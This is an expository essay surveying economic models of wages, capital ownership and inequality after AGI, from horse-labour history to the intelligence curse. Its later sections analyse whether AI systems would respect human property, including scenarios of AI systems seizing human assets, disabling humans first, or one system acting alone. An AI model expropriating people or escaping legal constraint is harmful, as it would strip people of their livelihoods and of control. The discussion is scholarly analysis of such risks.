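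Tabarrok expects people to keep moving up in this way. He suggests that once AI does the work of research students, everyone could run a research lab, or a company with AI staff. Some current evidence supports him. The AI agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do the engineering for a research project but could not judge which ideas to pursue. But that is a limit of present systems. AGI as defined here could run the lab too, and employers and customers would then need some other reason to pay people.

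### Who spends the money

The third difference is that people own the AI systems and will spend the income from them on things that other people can make. Tabarrok expects much of it to go to work that is hard to automate, such as healthcare and restaurant service, and some to handmade luxuries that people value as signs of status. He says the extra income from mechanised farming mostly went to goods and services that horses couldn't provide.

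That was true for some decades, but horses later made a partial recovery. By 1999 the United States had 5.3 million horses and other equines, almost all of them for recreation. Farms alone had more than in 1960. People had become rich enough to keep horses for pleasure, and a tractor is a poor substitute for a horse when people want to ride. This supports Tabarrok's view that rising incomes can create demand for what only one kind of worker can provide. But the 1999 population was still only about a fifth of the 1918 peak. Whether spending on work done by people would provide enough jobs for everyone who wanted one also depends on how widely the income from AI is spread.

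Tabarrok describes two ways his argument could fail, though he thinks both are unlikely. In his worst case, AI stops getting cleverer while robots improve greatly. The resulting robots are fairly expensive and about as capable as people, so they take many jobs without adding much to technology or income. In the other case, AI produces something that people can't make, and it stays expensive and takes a large part of everyone's spending. An example would be status goods in a virtual world where people spend most of their lives.

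The first of these resembles the history of the tractor more closely than he allows. For decades tractors were powerful but could do only a few jobs, and they took over farm work by becoming versatile. The robots would only have to cost less than a person at each job that still paid a living wage, even if they couldn't match people at everything.

### What horses could not do

The fall in horse numbers is not a forecast for the human population, because people controlled horses' breeding and nobody controls how many children people have in the same way. In 1920 the United States had more than eight million geldings (castrated males) and only 129,000 stallions. When horses became unprofitable, owners mostly stopped replacing them, and the average age of draft animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935. In 1940 only 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms went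 to federally inspected slaughterhouses, although the share was close to half by 1956.

The price of horses is a better warning for people than the number of horses. The price halved in ten years while animals still supplied most of the pulling power on American farms. Wages could similarly fall long before AI does most of the work.

But horses whose work lost value could not refuse to do it, learn a new trade, invest in tractor companies or vote. The Horse Association of America campaigned against tractors, but on behalf of people who made their living from horses. Farmers could act for themselves. When crop prices fell between the wars, partly because land that had fed horses now produced food for people, farmers pressed the government for help and got it.

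## What happens to wages if machines can do all work?

Horses kept some work as long as there were jobs that tractors couldn't do, but AGI would be able to do every job that people do. Economists who have modelled this case disagree about whether wages would fall, but most expect labour's share of income to shrink towards zero. Wages could still rise if total income grew faster than labour's share shrank.

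### Many more workers on the same land

Matthew Barnett's model for Epoch AI starts from a standard formula for a country's output,

Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ

where Y is output, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b are positive and add up to at most 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals the marginal product of labour, which is the extra output from one more unit of labour. Differentiating the formula with respect to L gives the wage,

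w = a·A·Lᵃ⁻¹·Kᵇ

If a is less than 1, the exponent on L is negative, so adding labour lowers the wage unless capital or technology grows too. Barnett treats AGI systems as extra workers who add to L.

Suppose a is two-thirds and b is one-third, and AGI systems do seven times as much work as people, so L grows eightfold. If capital stays the same, output quadruples but the wage halves. If capital also grows eightfold, output does too, and the wage returns to its original level.

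Barnett thinks capital could easily fall behind. Doubling the American railway network would take enormous effort, whereas the world's supply of compute doubles every few years. Cunningham, in *Taking AGI Literally*, supposes that 100 million AGI systems each do one person's work and that their number doubles every year. They would outnumber humanity in just over six years. His starting figure is roughly the number of top AI chips he expects in 2030, and nobody knows whether one chip could do one person's work.

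AGI systems could also build factories and do research, which would raise K and A. Barnett therefore thinks that wages could hold up or even rise for many years after AGI arrives. He is more pessimistic about the long run, because no investment can produce more of some resources. He adds land, W, to the formula:

Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ·Wᶜ

The three exponents now add up to 1. If labour and capital both grow by a factor s while land stays fixed, the wage changes by a factor of s⁻ᶜ. If c is 0.1 and labour and capital grow a thousandfold, the wage halves, so technology would have to become twice as productive to restore it.

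The same formula implies that the rent on land rises about 500-fold while the wage halves, so a day's pay rents only about a thousandth as much land as before. Better technology, which raises A, doesn't change that ratio because it increases wages and rents in the same proportion. At those rents, people could afford to eat only if farms produced far more food per hectare. Barnett imagines AGI systems competing for farmland to run computers on, until a person can't earn enough to buy food.

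He argues that technology can't improve forever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good reason to think progress will slow eventually, but it doesn't show whether that will happen this century or thousands of years from now.

Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. These are his guesses, since the model contains no dates. He accounts for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer people, and reluctance to trust AGI systems with government and management.

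### Why wages could rise first and collapse later

Barnett's formula treats all labour as one input, but machines are more likely to take over work one task at a time. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model this process. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. In their model, doing more of one task can't easily make up for a shortage of another.

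As an extreme example, suppose that making one product takes an hour of work on each of 100 tasks. There are 100 workers and 900 machines, and each worker and machine works one hour a day at the same speed.

| Tasks that machines can do | Products made per day | Workers' total pay, in products |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 80 | 5 | 5 |
| 89 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 95 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 |

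At first, automation helps workers because they can concentrate on fewer tasks. Workers are still scarce while some machines stand idle, so workers receive the full value of output. Once machines can do more than 90 tasks, there are more workers than the remaining tasks need. The surplus workers have to compete with machines, which lowers everyone's pay to the amount paid for a machine's work. Workers then earn no more than they did before any automation, although output is ten times as high.

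More machines can reverse the collapse in wages as long as some tasks still need people. With 9,900 machines and 95 automated tasks, the workers are scarce again, and they earn 20 products between them. But if machines can do all 100 tasks, their combined pay falls back to one product, however many machines there are.

Wages collapse less abruptly in Korinek and Suh's own simulations, because tasks can replace one another to a limited extent. In a simulation with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before machines can do 91%.

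Wages therefore depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. With the values that Korinek and Suh use, capital can grow by up to about 18% a year in the long run. Suppose machines take over a share r of the remaining human tasks each year. If r is no more than 9%, wages grow by about 2r a year. If r is between 9% and 18%, they grow by about twice the difference between 18% and r. Above 18%, investment can't keep up with automation and wages collapse. Wages therefore rise fastest, by about 18% a year, when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. At 15%, wages rise by only about 6% a year.

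These rates shouldn't be taken as forecasts, because they depend on the assumption that capital earns a gross return of 50% a year once machines can do everything, which is far more than most investments earn today. A lower return would slow investment, so wages would collapse at a lower rate of automation.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output and wages both grow at about 2%, much as they have in rich countries. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If machines can do everything within five years, wages collapse after about three years. In the last scenario, machines quickly take over many tasks, but some remain too hard for them. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year.

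These simulations assume all workers have the same skills. When Korinek and Suh let skills differ, a shrinking group of people who can still do the hardest tasks may earn more and more, while everyone else earns only what it would cost to have a machine do the same work.

Fixed resources make the outlook for wages worse, as Barnett argues. When minerals or another fixed input account for 10% of production, wages peak after about ten years even in the slow first scenario, and labour stops being scarce after about 25. Automated research has the opposite effect, since better technology raises wages along with every other kind of income. Korinek and Suh don't combine the two effects in one model, so their results don't show which would be stronger.

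### A small share of a very large income

Restrepo sets a limit on wages using a model of what happens after this transition. In the model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work but may leave people some of the less essential work, which he calls *supplementary*.

Suppose that only people repair power lines, and that replacing a repairer would take $500 worth of compute an hour. As the economy grows, it needs more power lines, but the number of repairers stays the same, so their pay rises. Once it passes $500 an hour, companies save money by using machines, so pay can't stay above that level. Potters' pay might never reach the cost of the compute that could replace them, because an economy can keep growing without more hand-made pottery.

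Once machines do all the bottleneck work, people add to what compute can produce, but the economy no longer needs them in order to grow. If the remaining human work is also of a kind that machines do, output is

Y = A(Q + H)

where A is now the price of a unit of compute, Q is the amount of compute, and H is the compute needed to replace all human workers. Since workers earn the value of the compute they save, the labour share is H/(Q + H). It is lower than this if some people do supplementary work that machines don't.

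At 10¹⁶ operations a second for each brain, the lower of the estimates that Restrepo cites, eight billion people are worth 8 × 10²⁵ operations a second. If machines could perform 10²⁸, people's share of income would be at most

8 × 10²⁵ / (10²⁸ + 8 × 10²⁵) ≈ 0.8%

The result depends heavily on the estimate for the brain. The higher estimate, 10¹⁸ operations a second, gives a share of 44%. The figure of 10²⁸ for compute is also only an illustration. It is ten million times the world's present capacity, or about 23 doublings. But the share falls towards zero at either brain estimate if compute keeps growing, and Restrepo cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second.

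Workers can earn more even if their share of output becomes tiny. If they receive $60 of $100 in output before AGI, and output then grows to $10,000 while their share falls to 0.8%, they receive $80. Restrepo's proof that workers as a group earn at least as much as before assumes that, in a zone without AI, they could go on producing what they used to.

Workers do better in an extension of the model where AI also does research. The formulas imply that wages rise with technology, although output grows faster. For example, if compute grows by 20% a year and β, which measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, is 2, wages rise by 10% a year (20% divided by β) and output by 30%.

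### Do workers really end up better off?

The zone without AI would need land and energy, and Barnett's main worry is that machines will compete with people for both. In the earlier example, land rents rose about 500-fold. If people in the zone had paid $10 in rent for every $100 they produced, the rent on the same land would now be about $5,000, so they could carry on as before only if they owned the land.

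Restrepo expects AI to ease such shortages. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, point out that his result would be restored only if AI could replace materials, space and energy as well as labour. That is a demanding condition. More power stations might keep energy cheap for a long time, but wages could still fall once any essential resource that AI can't replace runs short.

The proof also starts from an economy in which computers do no work. Thompson and colleagues argue that even if full automation is better for workers than no automation, it might not be better than today's partial automation. In the example with 100 tasks, workers earn one product both before automation and after it is complete, which is almost 90% less than they earn at the peak in between.

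How wages move from one level to the other depends on what limits AI. If the main limit is a shortage of compute, Restrepo finds that wages change gradually and their total rises throughout the transition. If compute is plentiful and the limit is AI's abilities, companies can automate a task as soon as somebody works out how. People whose last remaining task is automated suddenly lose the extra pay their scarce skill had earned, and total wages can also fall then.

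Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture of the two, because some tasks need far more compute than others. They also doubt that compute will keep growing as easily as Restrepo assumes. The performance of ordinary processors improved by 52% a year from 1994 to 2003, but by only 4% a year from 2015 to 2018. Graphics chips, which most AI systems use, have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. They cite an estimate that, in jobs computer vision could already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. A slow transition would give workers more time, but it would not change the long-run outcome in Restrepo's model.

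### Would people pay extra for human work?

These models mostly assume that buyers care about the result and not about who produced it. But people value some goods, such as live concerts, partly because a person provides them. If customers want enough of these *human-intrinsic goods*, workers could keep earning a large share of total income even when machines can do everything else.

Restrepo thinks enough compute could make up for a missing human touch. He imagines an AI therapist as skilled as the world's best, available at any hour and never tired, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a person. He also doubts that parents would refuse better medical treatment for a sick child just because a machine provided it. Thompson and colleagues reply that some work can't be replaced this way. They argue that sport is valuable because athletes struggle and achieve things, so a faster robot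 is no substitute for a sprinter.

The economist Philip Trammell shows how much difference even a mild taste for human work could make in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He gives people the following measure of satisfaction:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Here K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human-intrinsic goods. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human-intrinsic goods up to 1. People can live well without any human-intrinsic goods.

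But prices depend on how much satisfaction one more unit would add. Each extra machine-made good adds less than the one before, and eventually adds almost nothing. Human-intrinsic goods stay scarce because there are only so many people to provide them. If L stays at 1, labour's share of spending changes as follows.

| Machine-made goods (K) | Labour's share of spending |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 3 | 20% |
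| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

In this example, people end up spending nearly all their income on one another's performances. The same result holds with numbers other than 10. It holds whenever machine-made goods can provide only a limited amount of satisfaction, so that the value of an additional unit eventually falls by more than half each time their quantity doubles.

Human-intrinsic goods are also a luxury in Trammell's model. He works out prices for a society with five units of machine-made goods and one unit of human work per person. Anyone with less than about 38% of the average budget buys only machine-made goods, while an extremely rich person spends about five-sixths of their money on human work. A richer society could therefore want more human work even if the number of machines per person had not grown.

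Standard growth models overlook this possibility because they treat consumer goods and machines as the same product. In these models, the labour share stays high only if building machines also requires people, which is unlikely once robots can build robots. In Trammell's example, only the performances require people.

The economist Alex Imas thinks something similar will happen in practice. In *What will be scarce?*, he expects jobs and spending to move to a "relational sector", where customers partly pay for the human element. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that human involvement will stay scarce because people are naturally scarce.

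His evidence includes experiments on what makes people want a product. According to Fortune (2026), Imas and Kristof Madarasz found that people would pay roughly twice as much for the same good when they learned that some others, chosen at random, would not be allowed to buy it. In later work with Graelin Mandel, Imas found that this extra value fell sharply if AI had helped make the product, because people thought anything made with AI could easily be reproduced.

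These results support the idea that people will pay more for something scarce, and that AI can make a product seem less scarce. But they are only indirect evidence that people would spend most of their income on human work. The first experiment raised the good's value by excluding buyers, and the seller of a machine-made product could do the same.

### Why the taste for human work may not be enough

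Trammell expects human-intrinsic goods to slow the fall in the labour share but not reverse it, partly because other things will stay scarce too, including natural beaches, historical objects and minerals. Mining accounts for 1.2% of American output, while wages in the arts, entertainment and recreation account for less than 0.6%. Both shares are too small today to show which would dominate a much richer economy.

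Some machine-made goods may also stay valuable when they become plentiful. An army's strength depends partly on how many weapons its enemy has, so both sides may keep buying more, no matter how many they already have. Philanthropists might never run out of uses for their money, and rich people might spend almost any sum to live longer. The desire for status won't necessarily protect human work, because rich people can compete for status by owning companies instead of hiring musicians.

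Human company also takes time, which is scarce for everyone. In another version of the formula, Trammell writes

u = (1 − L)·N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

where L is now the fraction of people's time they spend on human-intrinsic goods, and N measures the quality of what machines provide. When machine-made goods are plentiful, the term in brackets after N is close to 1. If N is 0.8, an hour of human entertainment is better than an hour of machine entertainment, and people choose only the human kind. If N rises to 1.2, they choose none of it, even if it is free. For example, he expects nearly everyone eventually to prefer a driverless taxi to one with a human driver, even at no charge.

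The all-or-nothing result depends on assuming that the tenth hour of machine entertainment is as enjoyable as the first. Somebody who gets bored after six hours might still go to a concert in the evening. But the formula shows that human workers compete for customers' time as well as their money, so a low price isn't enough to keep them in work.

Trammell's broadest objection is that inventors keep creating new things to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend nearly everything on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. Similarly, nobody else could sell exactly the same drink as the original Coca-Cola, but competitors invented so many others that its share of American soft drink sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20%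 today. Intelligent machines could invent new products even faster.

The recent past mostly supports him. Trammell cites a 2023 study by Joachim Hubmer, which found that richer Americans spend more of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, but that the country's labour share still fell as it grew richer. Cunningham adds that over the last 200 years people have replaced local musicians with recordings, and local furniture makers with catalogues. But the machine-made versions were cheaper or better, so these changes don't show how people would choose if every product were cheap and only the human ones were scarce. Trammell concedes that people spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch the far stronger engines.

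Imas and Trammell also disagree about how well the spending of today's rich predicts spending in a much richer society. In a reply that Imas published, Trammell argues that billionaires' habits are a poor guide, just as a wealthy person's spending in medieval England would not have predicted an ordinary American's today. Imas agrees that AI will do more than make existing goods cheaper. No economy has been rich enough to settle the question, but the history of new products gives Trammell the stronger case.

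Even if the labour share did stay high, most people might not benefit, because a few famous performers could earn nearly all of it.

Society could also reserve work for people by law or custom. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for positions that people keep human even after machines can do them, which might include priest, judge and lawmaker. Enough of these jobs would keep labour scarce and wages growing. But if AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, it would be hard to justify reserving that job for humans.

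Reserving work for humans could also greatly reduce output. In the 20-year scenario, a government that wanted to maximise wage growth would start holding back automation after about 14 years. Wages would then keep rising instead of collapsing, but society would eventually give up almost all the output that full automation could have produced.

### Could people live on their wages?

Only Barnett compares future wages directly with the cost of staying alive. The other models show whether wages rise or fall, which isn't enough to tell whether they would cover food and housing.

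| Model | Wages | Labour share | Survival on wages alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett, for Epoch AI | May rise for many years, then fall as land and energy limit growth | Human workers' part falls towards zero as AGI systems multiply | Probably impossible in the long run, with a two in three chance that wages are below subsistence by 2125 |
| Korinek and Suh | Rise at first, then collapse if machines can do every task or automation outruns investment; automated research could raise them again | Can stay high if automation is slow, but falls towards zero after full automation | Not calculated; depends on how productive machines are and on which resources are scarce |
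| Restrepo | Higher on average than with no automation, if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources | Falls towards zero | Possible for the average worker on that condition, but not guaranteed for everyone |
| Trammell, for Forethought | Would rise in the simplest models, but could fall to zero if people prefer to spend their time on what machines provide | Probably falls towards zero, though human-intrinsic goods slow the fall | Not calculated; a few performers could earn most of the wages |

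## Could people live from what they own?

A retired couple with enough shares can live well without working. If machines did all the work, everyone might live that way, either from shares in the companies that own the machines or from taxes on the machines' owners. Nobody would then have to compete with AI for a wage.

### How small a share would be enough?

Suppose the world produces $100 trillion of goods and services a year, a little less than it does now. Giving each of its eight billion people $10,000 a year would take $80 trillion, or 80% of output. If machines raised output a hundredfold, the same payment would take only 0.8%. Output would grow that much in about 18 years at 30% a year, or in about 156 years at 3%.

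The payment has to keep its buying power. In the example based on Barnett's model, land rents rose about 500-fold, and anyone paying such a rent would need far more than $10,000. But if necessities stay affordable, the sum is small. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi also thinks a very small tax could make everyone rich, as long as people stay in control and can collect it.

Ownership is less reliable than a payment because growth multiplies only what people already have. If dividends rise a hundredfold, a woman whose shares pay her $500 a year will get $50,000, while a man who owns nothing will still get nothing.

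### Who owns the companies now?

The table shows how 100 people would split $10 million in dividends if they owned listed companies as unequally as Americans do. The ownership shares come from *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

| Households, by wealth | Share of listed stock, 2023 | Average dividends per person in the example |
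|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | $5.4 million |
| Next 9% | 39% | $433,000 |
| Next 40% | 6% | $15,000 |
| Poorest 50% | 1% | $2,000 |

An equal division would give everyone $100,000. Even the $2,000 figure is misleading, because many people in the poorest half would get nothing. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no stock, and about a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own.

About half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans is real estate, mostly their own homes. Trammell and Patel expect ordinary houses to gain little value from automation, since a house in Kansas City doesn't help produce chips or robots. Homeowners would still avoid paying rent, which could matter a great deal if rents rise, but they would need money for food.

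Many of the fastest-growing companies are also closed to ordinary savers. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. A large investor can pay experts to examine a private AI company, while someone with $1,000 usually can't invest in it.

The outlook is worse for poor countries. They have been catching up by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive, but this will stop helping once workers add little to production. Some could sell oil or minerals, but only about 5% of world income comes from natural resources, and foreigners own much of poor countries' resources, including about half of South Africa's.

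### Why saving could stop raising wages

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so when the rich saved and bought more equipment, the return on each piece fell. Wages rose, because the equipment was useless without workers.

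Suppose owners have $100 billion of machines that earn 10% a year, or $10 billion. They then double the number of machines. If there aren't enough workers to run them, the return might fall to 4%, so the owners would earn $8 billion and workers would gain. If the machines run themselves, the return might fall only to 9%, and the owners would earn $18 billion. Total income from capital rises whenever doubling the machines cuts the return by less than half.

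Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has been a poor substitute for labour, at least in the United States. They expect AI and robots to make it a better one. Saving would then make savers richer without raising anyone's wages.

Small differences in saving would also add up. Suppose two heirs start with equal fortunes that earn 30% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends a sixth of her income, so her fortune grows by 25% a year. The first heir is about seven times as rich as the second after 50 years, and about 50 times as rich after 100. The second heir is also extremely rich by then, so the problem is relative wealth rather than poverty.

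Economists often measure inequality with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. Trammell and Patel suggest that if everyone saved the same share and earned the same return after full automation, the figure for incomes might settle at around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect the income figure to keep rising beyond 0.95, because some people will save more than others and the rich will find better investments.

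Their likely winners start out very rich, spend little and take the right amount of risk. The *Kelly rule* gives that amount for someone who wants the fastest long-run growth. Suppose an investment either triples or becomes worthless each year, with equal chances. Someone who invests everything she has every year gets the highest average result, but has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of having anything left after ten years. If she invests half, her wealth doubles in a good year and halves in a bad one, so it typically doesn't grow in the long run. If she invests a quarter, which is the Kelly amount, her wealth grows by 50% in a good year and shrinks by 25% in a bad one, for long-run growth of about 6% a year.

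Today, the child of someone who wasted a fortune can earn a new one. If well-paid work disappeared, the family could not rebuild its wealth. Trammell and Patel therefore expect more rich people to leave their money in trusts that prevent heirs from spending it quickly.

### Would capital keep growing, and could a tax reach it?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that owners' share of income may rise but doubts that it would reach 100%. He says this would require either machines that replace people perfectly in every task, or capital that grows without limit. Capital can grow without limit only if new machines always earn more than the value they lose plus the return that savers demand for waiting. If a machine loses 30% of its value a year because better ones come out, and savers want 3%, it has to earn more than 33%. If earnings fall below that,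 owners stop adding machines, and their share of income might settle at 70% or 80%.

That would still leave workers with an income, but if labour's share of total income fell from 60% to 20%, the portion going to people who own no stocks would fall by two-thirds.

Albrecht also argues that a tax on capital would hurt workers as long as machines need them. Suppose savers insist on earning 4% after tax. If the government takes half of all income from capital, an investment has to earn 8% before tax. Nobody builds the machines that would have earned between 4% and 8%, so workers have less equipment, produce less and earn less. An agreement between all governments would stop owners from moving their money abroad, but they could still spend it instead of saving it.

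This is a good reason to be careful with such taxes during the transition. It is a weaker reason once people earn very little from work, because they have hardly any wages left to lose. The argument also leaves out what the government buys with the revenue. Zvi points out that payments to workers can raise what they consume, and he asks why it matters how easily capital replaces labour once it has already done so.

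Trammell and Patel concede that taxing capital would slow growth more than it does today. In one of several notes added to their essay in January 2026, they describe a tax that would avoid this in their basic case, a flat tax on consumption that the government pays back to everyone equally. It doesn't discourage saving, because it takes the same share whenever people spend, but it would still let ownership become ever more concentrated. In another note, added the day after Albrecht's article, they explain that by full automation they mean that production no longer needs people, though people might still work and wages might even be very high.

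Zvi agrees that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises but thinks their essay leaves the most doubtful premises unstated. It assumes that people will go on owning most capital, will make sensible decisions about it even though AI systems will be far cleverer, and will have a government that can collect taxes. He doesn't mind if someone else owns a galaxy as long as he can enjoy his own wealth in peace, but he worries that great wealth turns into power. Trammell and Patel share this worry, which is why they want to spread ownership as well as income.

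### Ways to share the income

Trammell and Patel think full automation would make sharing easier in one way, because a government would no longer have to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage them to work. But each proposal depends on an assumption that might be wrong.

| Proposal | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| A worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for the rich | Nearly all countries have to take part, or investment moves to those that don't. |
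| A tax on large inheritances that pays for grants to children | Rich people have to die and leave estates. Zvi expects AI to cure ageing. |
| A flat tax on consumption, which the state pays back equally | The state has to keep collecting it even as owners become more powerful. |
| A tax on land and other natural resources | It can't raise more than those resources earn. |
| Better access to fast-growing companies for small investors | People need savings to invest. |
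| A minimum that rich people must spend each year | Officials have to be able to tell spending from investment. Zvi expects enormous waste. |
| Public ownership of all capital | Whoever controls the state has to go on sharing the income. |

The worldwide tax would be the hardest to arrange, because fast growth makes it easier to move capital. Suppose an investor has the same amount in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and he puts all his new investment in the other. At a return of 5% a year, he would have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the other after about eight years. At 100%, this would take less than a year. The low-tax country might then outgrow the rest of the world and become too strong for anyone to punish.

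Taxing natural resources might raise enough to support people, though Trammell and Patel say it would not be enough to limit inequality, since these resources earn so little of world income. In the earlier example, 5% of an economy that has grown a hundredfold is $500 trillion, or $62,500 a year for each of eight billion people. Taxing land also doesn't drive it abroad or reduce its supply. So if countries failed to agree on taxing capital, everyone could still be paid well, as long as resources kept their share of income and the countries that had them were willing to pay people elsewhere.

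### Would property outlast its owners' usefulness?

All of this assumes that AI systems, or the people who control them, will respect the claims of people who produce nothing. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compared the problem to choosing a country to retire in. A pensioner needs the locals to obey the law and leave her savings alone, but she doesn't need them to want her skills or share her values. Hanson thought people could live comfortably among far more capable robots if the robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves.

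*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* starts from the idea that, at first sight, taking someone's property is profitable if the property is worth more than the cost of taking it plus whatever the owner would have produced with it. An idle owner produces nothing, so only the cost of taking her property protects her.

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that AI systems would have much to lose by taking people's property if they owned property too. Suppose people own $10 trillion and AI systems own $1,000 trillion. The AI systems would gain 1% by taking everything from people, but each of them might then fear being next. If that fear reduced the value of their own property by more than 1%, they would lose overall. Assadi's example is Alaska, which has about $1 trillion of property apart from what the federal government owns. The other 49 states could easily take it, but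 he thinks doing so would destroy trust in property rights everywhere.

The argument depends on whether an AI system would see taking human property as a threat to itself. White settlers in the United States could rely on property law among themselves while their governments took land from Native Americans. Assadi replies that taking the Cherokees' land hurt the United States, because it made other tribes distrust American offers and worsened the wars that followed. But taking the land did not destroy property rights among the settlers. A property rule that protects only AI systems might be just as stable.

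Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI system becomes powerful enough to act alone, if AI systems can coordinate so well that they don't need property rights, or if they agree to protect only one another. His worst historical case is Tasmania, where Europeans suddenly met a much weaker society and found no authority to negotiate with. He expects AI to join the economy gradually, which would give AI systems more reasons to rely on existing law. He puts the chance of an explosive improvement in AI software at only 5% to 10%.

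In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make the related proposal that AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue. They argue that under present law, people and AI systems would each do best by disabling the other first, whatever the other side does. If AI systems had these rights, both sides could gain more from a long series of small trades.

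Such rights could also shrink the human share of wealth. Zvi expects that if AI systems can own capital, they will invest better than people and eventually hold nearly all of it. People could still live well on a shrinking share of a growing economy, as the first example showed, but they would bid against much richer buyers for land and energy.

Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher whom Zvi quotes, mocks the belief that "private property will always be sacred and human". Economic models usually assume that property is secure, but a property right is often just an entry in a database. It has value only if a state can identify violators and is willing to act against them. If AI systems ran the databases, the courts and the police, anyone using these models would need to explain why those systems would keep enforcing human claims.

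The models also assume that people own the machines and that the machines have no goals of their own. AI systems with goals might be owners and consumers as well as equipment. People might even lose their property legally. The law gives children guardians because an adult could easily persuade a five-year-old to sign away a house. People might need similar protection from much cleverer trading partners.

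Hanson and Assadi give a real reason why AI systems might obey the law, but it is strongest while many AI systems of similar power depend on the same courts as people. It applies less if AI systems could easily set up their own courts.

### The intelligence curse

Property could also become insecure if human rulers' incentives change. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) argue that states build schools and hospitals largely because educated, healthy people pay more tax. Rulers also have reason to invest in people because citizens can vote them out or threaten to overthrow them. If AI does all the work, a state can live on taxes from a few AI companies and no longer needs workers' taxes. Drago and Laine call the resulting loss of reasons to invest in people the intelligence curse.

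The idea comes from the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries with valuable natural resources to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies. The Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, yet about 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. A government that gets its money from mines or oil wells has less need for productive citizens.

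But oil states differ. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had slightly more than $8,000 in resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor.

Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, attribute the difference to what rulers feared. Oman's ruler faced an organised movement that wanted to overthrow him, and he used oil money to win people over. Across countries, they found that secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher in oil states that had faced such a threat than in those that had not. Separatist movements did not have this effect, and neither did threats to governments without oil, which had less money to spend.

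Eibl and Hertog also criticise the statistics behind the resource curse. Many studies compare oil states with other countries of the same average income. Since oil raises that average, a poor country that found oil gets compared with one that has been rich for generations, which makes the oil state look worse than it should. Studies that avoid this have found that oil improves health and education on average.

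Norway shows that a state can share resource income without facing a revolt. Its public fund, which invests the country's oil income, is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. But Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research showing that most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. *It's the rents, stupid!* also concludes that impartial institutions can limit the damage.

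The evidence from oil states therefore supports a weaker claim than the word "curse" suggests. A government that doesn't need its people's work may neglect them, but it may also look after them if it fears them or if its institutions were good to begin with. Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil because it doesn't run out and could replace soldiers and officials. A ruler with robot soldiers would have less to fear from the kind of movement that helped Omanis. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that AI able to do every job would itself be dangerous, so a stable world in which a few rulers control it is implausible.

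### Would generous states lose to ruthless ones?

Even a government that wanted to support its people might be unable to afford it if it had ruthless rivals. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* imagines two states run by AI in which people no longer contribute to the economy. One devotes itself to its people's pleasure, while the other spends less on people and more on technology, grows stronger and may conquer the first. Drago and Laine also warn that a state that taxed AI to pay everyone an income could fall behind.

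Some historical evidence supports this. Drago and Laine cite a 2024 study in which McInnes and colleagues argue that states must organise themselves in ways that can survive competition. Bronze was scarce, so it favoured small warrior elites, while iron was plentiful enough to arm large armies, and power and wealth spread more widely. New technology can therefore favour states that treat most people worse or better.

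How much a generous state loses depends on how its spending grows. Suppose two states start with equal economies that would grow by 30% a year if they reinvested everything. The ruthless state does, while the generous state spends 20% of its output on its people and so grows by 24% a year. After a century, the ruthless state's economy is about 113 times as large. If the generous state spends 1% instead, the ruthless state's economy ends up only about 26% larger.

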